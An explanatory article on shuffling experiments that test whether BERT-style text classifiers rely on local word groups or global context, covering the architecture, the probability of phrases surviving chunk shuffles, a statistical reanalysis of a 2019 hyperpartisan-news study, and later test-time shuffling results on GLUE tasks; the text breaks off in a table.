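# Do transformer text classifiers rely on local word groups or global context? What shuffling experiments show

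## What a BERT-style classifier reads and what shuffling removes

A text classifier assigns a label to a piece of text, such as whether a review is positive or negative, whether a news article is hyperpartisan, or whether two questions mean the same thing. BERT, a neural network that Google released in 2018, became a standard starting point for building such classifiers. It is a transformer, a type of network that can relate any word in the input to any other, however far apart they are. But a particular classifier may not use that ability. The phrase "a complete waste of time" is usually enough to identify a film review as negative, so a classifier that has learned to spot such phrases could score well without connecting the opening of a review to its end.

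To test whether a classifier relies on local word groups or global context, researchers put the words of a text in random order, or cut the text into short groups and reorder the groups, and then measure how far accuracy falls. A small fall suggests that the classifier did not rely much on the information the shuffle removed. Interpreting the result therefore requires working out carefully what that information was.

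The question has practical consequences for people who use classifiers. Drissi, Sandoval and colleagues (2019), in *Harvey Mudd College at SemEval-2019 Task 4*, built a BERT classifier for hyperpartisan news and noted that readers may reasonably want to know why it flagged an article. If the classifier reacts to phrases, it will probably flag an article that quotes an extremist in order to rebut him, and a careful propagandist can evade it by rewording a few sentences. Hessel and Schofield (2021), in *How effective is BERT without word ordering?*, give a different reason. An archive can sometimes release only word counts, not the running text, because of copyright or privacy, and a classifier that doesn't need word order can work from those counts.

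### How a text becomes a label

BERT reads text as word pieces, each either a whole common word or a fragment of a rarer one. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), which used the same method, gives the example of a headline about jet makers in which "Jet" becomes "J" and "et", "feud" becomes "fe" and "ud", and the other words stay whole. BERT has a vocabulary of 30,000 pieces and splits "flightless" into "flight" and "less". Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, also put a special classification marker before every input and a separator between the two texts when the task involves a pair.

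Each piece then becomes a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the smaller of the two published BERT models. This vector is the sum of three parts. One represents the piece itself, one records whether it belongs to the first or the second text, and one, the position embedding, encodes its place in the input. The position embedding alone gives the word "good" a different starting vector in third place than in fortieth place. BERT learns one position embedding for each of 512 places during training, so it can't accept input longer than 512 pieces.

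The vectors pass through a stack of layers (12 in the smaller model, 24 in the larger), and the core of each layer is self-attention. For every piece, the layer scores how relevant each piece of the input is to it, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted sum of all the vectors. Writing x_i for the vector at place i:

score(i, j) = (Q x_i) · (K x_j) / √d

weight(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / Σ_l exp(score(i, l))

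output(i) = Σ_j weight(i, j) · V x_j

Q, K and V are learned matrices, and d is the length of the vectors Q x_i. Each layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel. The formula does not favour nearby words over distant ones. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, presents this as an advantage because self-attention links any two positions in one step, whereas in a recurrent network, the older design, a signal has to travel through every word in between.

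After the last layer, the vector at the classification marker can contain information from the whole input. A classification layer multiplies this vector by a matrix with one row per label and converts the results into probabilities. For two labels, the matrix adds 1,536 weights to a model of 110 million.

Training happens in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns from general text, which for Devlin and colleagues was 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia. They picked 15% of the word pieces at random, replaced most of those with a mask token, and trained the model to recover the originals from the rest of the text. They also trained it to judge whether one passage really followed another. Fine-tuning adds the classification layer and trains the whole model a little further on labelled examples of one task, usually for two to four passes through the data.

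Devlin and colleagues considered it critical to pretrain BERT on whole documents rather than shuffled sentences, so that the training data would include long continuous stretches of text. But long inputs take more computation, so they ran 90% of the training steps on inputs of 128 word pieces and only the last 10% on inputs of 512. The position embeddings past the 128th place were therefore trained only in that last 10% of steps, which matters for any question about distance.

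### Without positions, a bag of words

Without position embeddings, BERT has no information about word order. The attention formula depends on the positions i and j only through the vectors x_i and x_j, which would then depend only on the pieces themselves. Reordering the text would reorder the terms of a sum without changing its value, so each piece would get the same output as before, in its new place. The other operations in a layer treat each vector separately, so the same holds after every layer. The final vector at the classification marker would therefore be identical for every ordering of the text, and so would the label.

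Dufter, Schmitt and Schütze (2021), in *Position Information in Transformers*, give the argument in one line of matrix algebra. Let X hold the input vectors as rows, let A hold the scores, and let P be a matrix that permutes rows. Reordering the input turns X into PX and A into PAPᵀ, and then

softmax(PAPᵀ) · PXV = P · softmax(A) · PᵀP · XV = P · softmax(A) · XV

because PᵀP is the identity. Cirrincione (2026), in *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers*, states the consequence as a theorem: a transformer with no positional signal cannot solve any task that is sensitive to word order. "The cat chases the dog" and "the dog chases the cat" would be one and the same input.

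A bag of words is a text reduced to which words occur and how often. A position-free transformer can still respond to combinations, such as "not" and "good" appearing in the same review, and with 110 million parameters it can respond to very intricate ones. Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, describe such models as "heavily overparameterised bags-of-words". However many parameters it has, such a model cannot distinguish "good, not bad" from "bad, not good", which contain the same words.

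All this holds for models like BERT, in which every piece attends to everything on both sides. In GPT-type text generators, each piece attends only to what precedes it, and *Transformer Dissection* (2019) proved that this restriction breaks the symmetry. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022) found the effect in trained models. A left-to-right model without position encodings had no positional information in its first layer but had acquired it by the fourth. BERT gets information about order only from its position embeddings, so shuffling a text keeps the same pieces and the same positions but changes which piece is in which position.

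### Cutting a text into chunks

A chunk shuffle with chunk size n cuts a text into consecutive groups of n units and puts the groups in random order, keeping the order within each group. In a full shuffle, n = 1, so every unit moves separately. *Out of Order* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2020) illustrates its experiments with an eight-word question from Quora: "How can smoking marijuana give you lung cancer?" The results below for chunk sizes 1 and 2 come from that paper.

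| Chunk size | Groups | A possible result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | (How can smoking marijuana) (give you lung cancer) | give you lung cancer How can smoking marijuana? |
| 2 | (How can) (smoking marijuana) (give you) (lung cancer) | smoking marijuana lung cancer give you How can? |
| 1 | each word alone | marijuana can cancer How you smoking give lung? |

At chunk size 2, "lung cancer" stays together only because it happens to fall within one chunk. Adding one word at the start ("So how can smoking marijuana...") would split both "smoking marijuana" and "lung cancer".

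At chunk size 4 there are only two groups, so they have only two possible orders, one of which is the original. A random shuffle therefore leaves the text unchanged half the time. Pham and colleagues avoided this by reshuffling until the result differed from the original.

### Three things that go by the name of context

People who say that a classifier "uses context" may mean any of three things, and shuffling treats them very differently.

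Local order is the order of units within a few positions of one another. It distinguishes "not good, but short" from "good, but not short".

Long-range order is the order of units or phrases that are far apart in the text. A review that opens with "dull" and closes with "gripping" describes a film that improves. Swapping the two words makes the review describe a film that gets worse, even though each phrase still means the same thing.

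Order-free global evidence is information from words spread over the whole text that does not depend on their order. Suppose a text has "senator" in its first paragraph and "traitor" in its last. Neither word alone is a sign of a partisan article ("traitor" might appear in a film review), but the two together are a strong sign. A classifier that uses this evidence has to combine information from both ends of the text, so it uses global context in one valid sense of the term.

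Shuffling doesn't remove this last kind of evidence at any chunk size, because the shuffled text contains exactly the same words. (The researcher must trim a long text to the model's limit before shuffling it, or the words themselves change.) So a classifier can use evidence from the whole text and still lose no accuracy when its input is shuffled, and classifiers that work in quite different ways can show the same drop in accuracy.

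### How much order survives

Chunk shuffles are meant to spare local order and destroy long-range order. They do this only approximately, and a little counting shows how approximately.

Take a phrase of k units and a chunk size n at least as large as k. The phrase may begin at any of the n places within a chunk, and it fits inside only if it begins at one of the first n − k + 1. If phrases fall at random relative to the cuts, the chance that a given phrase stays whole is therefore

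(n − k + 1) / n

Shuffling at chunk size 4 keeps three quarters of adjacent pairs whole, half of three-unit phrases, and a quarter of four-unit phrases. At chunk size 10, the figures are 90%, 80% and 70%. *Syntactic Perturbations Reveal Representational Correlates of Hierarchical Phrase Structure* (Alleman, Mamou and colleagues, 2021), which shuffled sentences in groups of one to seven words, describes such a shuffle as breaking contexts longer than n and preserving those of size n or smaller. The shuffle does break the longer contexts, but it also breaks many of size n or smaller. If accuracy at chunk size 4 stays close to normal, the classifier has kept most of its two-unit phrases and lost most of its four-unit ones, so the result is better evidence for reliance on pairs and triples than on groups of four.

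The same formula applies to units that are not adjacent. Two units d places apart share a chunk with probability (n − d)/n, or zero if d is n or more. Units in different chunks keep their original order half the time. Shuffling destroys long-range order by making it random, so "dull" still precedes "gripping" in half of the shuffled copies, but their order no longer carries any information.

A phrase that survives shuffling moves to a new place, so its words get different position embeddings. This probably matters less than one might expect. Dufter and colleagues compare "The cat chased the dog" with "Suddenly, the cat chased the dog". Every word of the original sentence shifts, but the meaning barely changes because the distances between those words stay the same.

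Shuffling also leaves some neighbouring chunks in their original order by chance. There are m! ways to arrange m chunks. Treating two neighbouring chunks as a single block leaves m − 1 blocks to arrange, so (m − 1)! of those arrangements keep the first chunk directly before the second. The probability that a given pair survives is therefore 1/m. There are m − 1 such pairs, so on average slightly less than one survives, however long the text is. This is negligible in a long article, but in a full shuffle of a five-word sentence, a fifth of the adjacent word pairs survive on average. Ravishankar and colleagues point to this kind of accidental overlap as one way in which shuffled short sentences still carry traces of normal English.

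These formulas assume a regular grid of cuts, which not every study used. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) picked the starting points of their groups at random, kept any words that no longer fitted into a full group as single items, and then required every item to leave its original place. In their example, a six-word sentence with groups of four yields one group and two single words. Three items can all change places in only two ways, and both keep one pair of neighbouring items together, so four of the sentence's five adjacent word pairs survive even though every item has moved.

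### Which text, and which units

A researcher can shuffle at three different points in a classifier's life, and the results answer different questions.

Pham and colleagues trained on normal text and shuffled only the evaluation examples. This tests the classifier that people would actually deploy. But shuffled text is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data, so a drop in accuracy may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the loss of something the task requires.

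Hessel and Schofield also fine-tuned on shuffled text, drawing a new order for each training example on every pass. This makes shuffled text familiar to the model, but it also produces a different classifier from one fine-tuned on normal text. They measured how well a model can do the task without word order. A model fine-tuned on normal text might still rely on order, even if the task doesn't require it.

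Sinha and colleagues shuffled words at the earliest stage, in the general text used for pretraining, then fine-tuned on ordinary sentences. A good score in this design means that most of what pretraining contributes does not depend on natural word order. However, the classifier was still fine-tuned on normal text and may have learned some word order from it. A task can therefore look insensitive to order in one design and sensitive in another without contradiction.

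The choice of unit also matters. Pham and colleagues, Hessel and Schofield, and Sinha and colleagues shuffled words, while Drissi and colleagues shuffled word pieces. A full shuffle of words keeps "flight" next to "less" in "flightless". A full shuffle of word pieces separates them, so it breaks up words as well as changing their order and should hurt performance more. (When whole words are shuffled in pretraining, the pieces within each word stay in order, which gives the model some information about natural order.) Chunk sizes aren't equivalent across the two methods either, because four word pieces make up at most four words and sometimes only one or two.

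The studies also differ in smaller decisions. Pham and colleagues kept the closing punctuation in place and shuffled only one sentence per example, even in tasks with two texts. Hessel and Schofield lowercased all text and removed the punctuation.

### The GLUE tasks

Most of these experiments used tasks from GLUE, a set of nine English language-understanding tasks that Wang, Singh and colleagues assembled from existing datasets in *GLUE* (2018). GLUE is old for this field but still in use, and *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) evaluates on five of its tasks. Seven of the nine tasks matter here. The last column gives the majority baseline, which is the accuracy from always predicting the most common label, calculated from the validation-set label shares in *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* (2023).

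| Task | What the classifier has to decide | Majority baseline |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA | whether a sentence is acceptable English | 69.1% |
| SST-2 | whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative | 50.9% |
| QNLI | whether a sentence from Wikipedia contains the answer to a question | 50.5% |
| QQP | whether two questions from Quora mean the same | 63.2% |
| MRPC | whether two sentences from the news mean the same | 68.4% |
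| RTE | whether one text follows from another | 52.7% |
| MNLI | whether a statement follows from another, contradicts it, or neither | 35.5% |

Because baselines differ between tasks, an accuracy of 70% would be respectable on RTE but close to worthless on MRPC. For CoLA, researchers usually report the Matthews correlation instead of accuracy, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 for uninformed guessing.

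CoLA is also the one task where word order is a large part of what is being tested, since shuffling a grammatical sentence nearly always makes it ungrammatical. Five of the other tasks present a pair of texts, and shuffling preserves one obvious clue, the number of words the two texts share. Wang and colleagues knew that classifiers could use this clue as a shortcut, so when they built QNLI they removed the pairs with little overlap to keep a classifier from labeling a sentence as an answer just because it repeated the question's words.

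## The 2019 news experiment that shuffled word pieces in chunks

A hyperpartisan article looks like ordinary news but takes an extreme side, either ignoring opposing views or attacking them fiercely. Kiesel, Mestre and colleagues (2019) give this definition in *SemEval-2019 Task 4*, which describes a competition they organised to detect such articles automatically. They treated left-wing and right-wing articles alike because earlier work had found that the two extremes are closer in style to each other than to the mainstream.

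Three people rated each article on a five-point scale. The organisers discarded articles on which the raters disagreed too much or settled on "not sure", which left 1,273. They released 645 and kept 628 for a hidden test. Agreement between raters on the remaining articles was still only 0.5 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Some of the labels are therefore debatable, and a classifier can be marked wrong for a defensible answer.

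Drissi and colleagues placed tenth of 42 teams, classifying 77.1% of the hidden articles correctly. For their own experiments, they split the 645 released articles 80/20 (516 for training and 129 for validation) and fine-tuned the larger BERT model on inputs cut to 100 word pieces. To find out what kind of context the model used, they shuffled the word pieces in chunks of various sizes, an idea from a study of image classifiers.

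The accuracies below come from the paper. Each count is the accuracy multiplied by 129, and the last column gives a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true accuracies that would fit the observed score.

| Chunk size (word pieces) | Validation accuracy | Articles right, of 129 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (full shuffle) | 67.4% | 87 | 59.0–74.9% |
| 2 | 62.8% | 81 | 54.2–70.6% |
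| 3 | 75.2% | 97 | 67.1–81.8% |
| 4 | 83.0% | 107 | 75.5–88.5% |
| 5 | 76.0% | 98 | 67.9–82.5% |
| 10 | 82.2% | 106 | 74.7–87.8% |
| 20 | 76.7% | 99 | 68.7–83.2% |
| 50 | 79.8% | 103 | 72.1–85.9% |
| Unshuffled | 84.5% | 109 | 77.3–89.7% |

Drissi and colleagues concluded that the model benefits mainly from local context. Shuffling single word pieces greatly reduced accuracy, whereas shuffling groups of four or more left it at about 80%. They reasoned that if the classifier had depended on the order of a passage's parts, shuffling the larger chunks should have hurt it too.

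### Input length and slices of an article

Two other results in the paper point the same way. Accuracy was consistently high for two BERT models reading different proportions of the articles. The best combination of input length and learning rate (how far each training step moves the model's weights) tested reached 86.1% accuracy, with 111 articles classified correctly, two more than the unshuffled model in the table. A classifier that needed a whole article to judge its slant should have been less accurate with the shorter inputs.

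Drissi and colleagues also cut each article into five slices and had the model label each slice separately. They reported strong consistency, with independent slices of the same article getting identical labels. A model that simply favoured the more common label would be much less consistent. If it randomly labelled 72% of slices "not hyperpartisan", matching the share of such articles they reported, all five slices of an article would agree only about a fifth of the time (0.72⁵ + 0.28⁵ ≈ 0.20).

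So a slice usually holds enough evidence for a label, and the evidence recurs through the article. I would be careful about taking this further, though, because

 the slices of one article also share a subject and a publisher. An article about a divisive politician will probably name that politician in every slice. Within a slice, the model was also free to connect words at opposite ends. The consistency bears on how much text the classifier needs and says little about whether it needs the order.

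### A difference of two articles

The conclusion rests on comparing 84.5% accuracy on normal text with 83.0% on text shuffled in chunks of four word pieces. On 129 articles, that is 109 correct answers against 107.

A score on a sample of articles differs by chance from the score the same classifier would get on all such articles. For an accuracy p measured on n articles, the usual size of that difference is the standard error:

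√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.8 × 0.2/129) ≈ 0.035

At 80% accuracy, the standard error is therefore about 3.5 points, and the 95% interval is about seven points either way. The competition's winning system scored 82.2% on the 628 hidden articles and 85.1% on a subset of about a third of them. Kiesel and colleagues attributed the rise to variations in the small dataset.

The intervals in the table use a formula by Wilson, which for n articles and z = 1.96 is

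(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The interval's midpoint is the accuracy after adding about four imaginary articles, half of them classified correctly and half incorrectly. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend this interval or a Bayesian one for small test sets, because the textbook interval (the accuracy plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) tends to be too narrow. In their simulations with 100 test items, textbook intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion for text classifiers tested on small samples.

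The ordinary formula for comparing two accuracies gives an interval from about −7 to +11 points for the two-article difference, so shuffling in chunks of four might lower the classifier's accuracy by ten points or not at all.

The rises and falls further down the table are no more informative. Accuracy goes from 83.0% at chunk size 4 to 76.0% at 5, back up to 82.2% at 10 and down to 76.7% at 20, and it is hard to think of a mechanism that would produce this. Chance is enough. If five equally accurate models each faced their own random sample of 129 articles, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 3.6 points. The five scores from chunk size 4 upwards have one of 3.1. (The models in fact shared the same articles, which should reduce the variation, but each also had its own round of training, which adds some.)

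Because the articles were the same, a more sensitive comparison exists in principle. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, describe the standard one, McNemar's test, which looks only at the items that exactly one of two classifiers got right. If one classifier alone was right on b items and the other alone on c, the statistic is

(b − c)²/(b + c)

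and it has to exceed 3.84 for significance at the 5% level. For chunk size 4 against unshuffled text, b − c is 2, so the statistic can't exceed 2 however the errors fall. No pattern of right and wrong answers would make that difference significant.

The drop from chunk size 4 to 5 is closer to significance. Here b − c is 9, so the drop would be significant if b + c were 21 or less. A regression that Card and colleagues fitted to strong GLUE models predicts a b + c of about 23 for classifiers this accurate, though it is only a rough guide here. Even a significant result would not mean much, since this is the largest of the ten pairwise gaps among those five rows.

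How many articles would it take? *Statistical primer*, a guide to sample sizes for medical researchers, gives a formula for comparing two proportions in separate samples. With a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, *Statistical primer* puts the number needed in each group at

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p̄ is the average of p₁ and p₂. To tell 84% from 82%, n comes to about 5,500 articles per condition. That is more than four times as many hand-labelled articles as the competition had in total. Testing both models on the same articles makes this cheaper: in an example that Card and colleagues work through, two classifiers have the same outcome on 90% of items, and about 2,000 items are enough to detect a two-point gap. With 500 items, the chance of detecting it falls to about one in four.

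By the same formula, a test on 129 articles has an 80% chance of detecting a fall of about 14 or 15 points from 84.5%. Only chunk sizes 1 and 2 produced falls that large.

### The score for always giving the same answer

Drissi and colleagues reported that about 72% of the articles were not hyperpartisan. This presumably describes the validation set, because *Data for PAN at SemEval 2019 Task 4*, the description that accompanies the dataset, counts 407 such articles among the 645, or 63%. (A random split would produce a validation set this lopsided only once or twice in a hundred tries, so the discrepancy is a little odd.)

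If the majority class made up 72% of the validation set, always guessing that class would get 93 of the 129 articles right. The fully shuffled model got 87 and the model with chunks of two got 81, so both did worse than this baseline. If the share was 63%, the baseline would be 81 or 82 articles. The model with chunks of two would then match it almost exactly, and the fully shuffled model would be slightly above it. In both cases, accuracy gives little evidence that the models had learned to recognise hyperpartisan news.

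But accuracy is a poor measure for this. Anglin points out that it can be high for a classifier that rarely or never finds the category of interest. Here the reverse can also happen: a classifier can find many of the hyperpartisan articles but raise enough false alarms to end up below the baseline. One team in the competition used only single-word counts and scored 70.4% on the hidden test, where half the articles were hyperpartisan and guessing would give 50%, so its system had plainly learned something. Yet its published error rates imply an accuracy of only about 74% on a set that is 72% non-hyperpartisan, two points above the baseline. The interval for the fully shuffled BERT model just reaches 74%, so the model may have been about as good as a word counter, or it may have been guessing. The accuracies alone can't distinguish these possibilities, but separate figures for the two kinds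 of article would help.

The unshuffled model scored 84.5%, which was only 16 articles better than the baseline. The five models with chunks of four or more scored about 80% and beat the baseline by 14, 5, 13, 6 and 10 articles, an average of 9.6. They therefore kept about 60% of what the unshuffled model had gained from reading the text. This estimate is very rough, and for chunk sizes 5 and 20 the intervals include the baseline. Still, the comparison makes it less natural to conclude from the table that shuffling chunks hardly matters.

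The same arithmetic explains part of the gap between the validation results and the team's 77.1% accuracy on the hidden test. On that balanced test, their system identified 67.8% of the hyperpartisan articles and about 86% of the others correctly. Those rates would give about 81% accuracy on the validation mix. Some of the remaining gap may come from publisher overlap. The organisers kept publishers in the released articles out of the hidden test so that classifiers could not benefit from recognising a house style, but an 80/20 split of the released articles may put the same publisher in both parts.

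### What the models trained on

Drissi and colleagues say they shuffled the text during training, but not whether they also shuffled the validation articles. If they shuffled both, each row shows how well BERT can learn the task from text in that condition. If they left the validation articles in normal order, each row shows how well a model trained on scrambled text classifies ordinary text, and a low score could come from the mismatch. Either way, each row reports a different classifier, so the table does not test what the classifier trained on normal articles relies on.

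The intervals also leave out variation between separate training runs. Devlin and colleagues found that fine-tuning the larger BERT was sometimes unstable on small datasets, so they ran it several times. The training set here had 516 articles. The accuracies all correspond to whole numbers of articles, which is consistent with a single run per chunk size. The accuracy after a full shuffle is also uncertain because the abstract gives it as approximately 60% and the table as 67.4%, a difference of about ten articles.

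The settings probably favoured the unshuffled model, because the team tuned them on unshuffled text. They also used the same validation articles for tuning and for the later comparison, which tends to inflate the unshuffled model's scores somewhat. The shuffled models used the same settings, and a learning rate that suits normal text may be a bad one for scrambled text. This could account for some of the collapse at chunk sizes 1 and 2. The bias would make shuffling look more harmful than it is, so it does not undermine the claim that shuffling in larger chunks lowers scores only slightly.

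The limit on input length matters more for conclusions about global context. The model never received more than 100 word pieces, perhaps a paragraph or two, so the experiment could not detect whether it used connections between distant parts of a long article. (Later experiments gave models much longer inputs from the same dataset.) At chunk size 50 there are only two chunks, so half of all random shuffles change nothing. The 79.8% score at that size is therefore close to a second measurement of normal text, yet it is lower than the score for chunks of four.

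### The part of the result that holds up

The drop at the smallest chunk sizes is too large to be explained by the choice of articles. The gap between unshuffled and fully shuffled text is 22 articles, or 17 points, with an interval from about 7 to 27 points. The gap between chunk sizes 2 and 4 is 20 points, with an interval from about 10 to 31 points. BERT, at least when trained this way, needed something for this task that was present in groups of four word pieces and largely missing from pairs.

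The experiment doesn't establish that four is the threshold. The model classified ten fewer articles correctly with chunks of three than with chunks of four, and chance could easily produce that difference. A good score at chunk size 4 also doesn't mean that the model used four-piece phrases, because the cuts break most of those. Some of the recovery may come from keeping the pieces of rarer words together, which has more to do with spelling than with context.

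A rival entry provides stronger evidence that the task can be done locally. *Team QCRI-MIT at SemEval-2019 Task 4* (2019) describes a logistic regression, a simple weighted sum of features, that used short sequences of words and characters and scored 72.9% on the hidden test. Drissi and colleagues' BERT system scored 77.1% on the same 628 articles. The simpler system could not represent the order of distant phrases, yet it achieved more than four fifths of BERT's margin over guessing. Short word groups are therefore enough for most of the accuracy that BERT reached on this task. This comparison doesn't show whether BERT itself relied on them. Testing that would require shuffling the input of a classifier trained on normal text.

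## Shuffling the input of a classifier that is already trained

Test-time shuffling reorders the words in the evaluation examples without changing the trained classifier. Three teams ran such tests in 2020 and 2021, and all found that most of the classifier's answers stay the same even when every word changes position.

### Six tasks, three chunk sizes

Pham and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and two later models of the same design, RoBERTa and ALBERT, on six binary GLUE tasks. For each model, they kept only the test examples that the model classified correctly and in which the text to be shuffled was a single sentence of more than three words. They then discarded examples of the more common label until both labels were equally frequent. Accuracy on the unshuffled examples is therefore 100%, and random guessing would give 50%.

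In tasks with two texts, they shuffled the question in QNLI, the first sentence in QQP and MRPC, and, in RTE, the statement that may or may not follow from the other text. The table gives the percentage of examples still classified correctly, averaged over the three models and ten random shuffles.

| Task | Full shuffle | Chunks of 2 | Chunks of 3 | Two nouns swapped | Sensitivity to full shuffle |
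|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 50.7 | 54.0 | 56.4 | 71.8 | 0.99 |
| RTE | 75.7 | 81.9 | 85.2 | 85.9 | 0.49 |
| QQP | 83.2 | 88.0 | 89.0 | 86.9 | 0.34 |
| MRPC | 83.9 | 87.1 | 89.4 | 96.5 | 0.32 |
| SST-2 | 84.0 | 88.4 | 90.6 | 97.8 | 0.32 |
| QNLI | 89.4 | 93.9 | 95.3 | 94.3 | 0.21 |

The last column is a word-order sensitivity score that Pham and colleagues defined as

s = (100 − p) / (100 − b)

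where p is the accuracy after shuffling and b is the accuracy of guessing. The score is 0 if shuffling changes nothing and 1 if it reduces the model to guessing. For QNLI it is (100 − 89.4)/(100 − 50) = 0.21.

On CoLA, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is acceptable English, the models called most shuffled sentences unacceptable. That is correct for the shuffled text, but it counts as an error whenever the original sentence was acceptable. So these models do respond to word order when the task depends on it. On the other five tasks, they mostly gave the same answers as before shuffling. A larger RoBERTa model behaved much the same, keeping 74% of its correct answers on RTE and 91% on QNLI.

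For RoBERTa, the selection left about 25,000 examples in QQP but only 202 in MRPC and 144 in RTE, where the margin of error is around seven points either way. The gap between RTE and QNLI is too large to be due to chance, but the ranking of QQP, MRPC and SST-2 could easily change with another sample.

A full shuffle breaks up phrases as well as the sentence. An answer that survives it can't have depended on word order within a local group, so the 84% on SST-2 is evidence for reliance on individual words (or on combinations of words regardless of order). The evidence about phrases is how much accuracy returns as the chunks grow. On SST-2, the loss shrinks from 16.0 points to 11.7 with chunks of two and 9.4 with chunks of three. Those chunks keep about half and two thirds of adjacent pairs, so if the loss came only from broken pairs and were proportional to them, it should have shrunk to about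 8 and 5 points. QNLI comes close to that pattern, with losses of 10.6, 6.2 and 4.7 points. SST-2 and RTE don't, so on those tasks something beyond pairs matters too. It could be longer phrases, the order of the whole sentence, or the oddness of the input.

### Swapping two nouns

Shuffled text is gibberish, so it isn't clear how a good classifier should label it. Pham and colleagues therefore also tried swapping two random nouns, which usually leaves a grammatical sentence with a different meaning. One QNLI question became "How long did Apollo manage the Phillips missions?", and the RoBERTa classifier still judged that a sentence about Phillips managing Apollo answered it.

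On SST-2, keeping the old answer after a swap is usually right, because exchanging two nouns rarely turns praise into criticism. The paraphrase tasks are better evidence, because a swap there is more likely to change the correct answer. In QQP, the swap changed 13.1% of the model's answers. The model had called half of the pairs duplicates, and it still called at least 74% of those duplicates after the swap, even if every changed answer was among them. The same calculation for MRPC gives at least 93%. Some swaps preserve the meaning, as in "cats and dogs", but surely not such a large share of them.

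Still, swapping two nouns lowered the QQP models' scores by 13.1 points, most of the 16.8-point drop from shuffling all the words. These drops are hard to explain if the models treat their input as a pure bag of words, because then neither change would affect the scores.

### Sorting and reversing

In *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021) sorted words alphabetically, reversed their order, or shuffled them repeatedly until no adjacent pair from the original remained. They measured RoBERTa's agreement, the share of examples whose predicted label stays the same, over all validation examples, including those the model had got wrong. SNLI in the table is an older dataset with the same task as MNLI.

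| Reordering | MNLI | SNLI | QQP | MRPC | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted | 79.1% | 82.6% | 88.3% | 81.1% | 83.3% |
| Reversed | 76.9% | 75.1% | 86.8% | 77.9% | 82.5% |
| Shuffled | 79.4% | 81.1% | 88.4% | 80.4% | 84.8% |

On all five datasets, reversing the texts did slightly more harm than a shuffle that separates every pair of neighbouring words. Reversal keeps each word next to the same neighbours and only swaps left and right, so it should have done less harm if classifiers responded mainly to which words stand close together. One possible reason is that classifiers recognise the word groups they have learned only in their original order. Another is that reversal can produce a misleading sentence, as when "man bites dog" becomes "dog bites man", where a shuffle produces a meaningless one.

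Pham and colleagues' selection of correctly classified examples, which are probably easier than average and might exaggerate a model's stability, seems to matter little on SST-2 and QQP. Their RoBERTa model kept 84.3% of its correct answers on SST-2 and 87.7% on QQP, close to the 84.8% and 88.4% agreement that Gupta and colleagues found without any selection. Balancing the labels matters more, because about 63% of QQP pairs are non-duplicates, and a model that answered "not duplicate" to all shuffled pairs would reach roughly 63% agreement.

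RoBERTa's confidence, the probability it assigned to its chosen label, fell only slightly when the input was shuffled. The average went from 98.3% to 94.9% on MNLI and from 99.8% to 99.2% on SST-2. Fine-tuned networks tend to be overconfident, so this is weak evidence that the shuffled text was easy for the model to classify. Gupta and colleagues tried three standard corrections for overconfidence, and agreement on the shuffled MNLI examples changed by less than two points.

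People find such text much harder. Crowd workers judged 94% of the shuffled sentences meaningless, compared with 8% of intact sentences. Gupta and colleagues asked workers to label altered MNLI examples anyway, reconstructing the text as best they could. The workers got 35% right, compared with 77% for intact examples and 33% for guessing. On SST-2, they got 49% of altered examples and 83% of intact ones right.

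The 35%, however, pools nine kinds of alteration, and only some of them reorder words. Others delete the less important half of the words or replace them with random ones. A fairer comparison is with RoBERTa's average agreement over the same nine alterations, which was 71.7% on MNLI. Even this comparison is imperfect, because the 71.7% measures agreement with the model's own earlier answers instead of with the correct labels. A large gap between people and the model remains, but the experiment did not measure how well people do on shuffled text alone.

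### A hundred shuffles of every example

A single shuffle may happen to preserve or destroy whatever matters in a sentence, so in *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) made 100 shuffled versions of each example and looked at the distribution of answers. (This study is separate from the pretraining experiment by Sinha, Jia and colleagues.) They used MNLI and other natural language inference datasets. They shuffled both texts in each example, moving every word from its original position, and dropped examples with sentences too short to give 100 different orders, which removed about a third of the MNLI set they used.

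For example i with correct label yᵢ, the basic quantity is the share of its q = 100 shuffled versions that the model M labels correctly:

aᵢ = (1/q) Σⱼ 1[M(shuffled version j of example i) = yᵢ]

The permutation-acceptance measures all summarise this number, aᵢ. One is the share of examples for which aᵢ exceeds a threshold. With the lowest threshold, an example counts if the model labels at least one of its 100 shuffled versions correctly. Another threshold is one third, the success rate of guessing. The remaining measures are averages of aᵢ, one over the examples the model classified correctly in their original order and one over those it got wrong in that order but right in at least one shuffled version.

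In the headline result, RoBERTa gave the correct label to at least one of 100 shuffled versions for 98.7% of MNLI examples, while its ordinary accuracy was 90.6%. This is very weak evidence that RoBERTa ignores word order, because a program that picked one of the three labels at random would score practically 100%. Its probability of missing all 100 times is (2/3)¹⁰⁰, or about 2 in a billion billion. The table compares RoBERTa's results with those expected from this random guesser and from a hypothetical pure bag-of-words classifier that has RoBERTa's accuracy and gives the same answer for every ordering.

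| Measure | RoBERTa | Random guesser | Pure bag of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples with at least one version accepted | 98.7% | nearly 100% | 90.6% |
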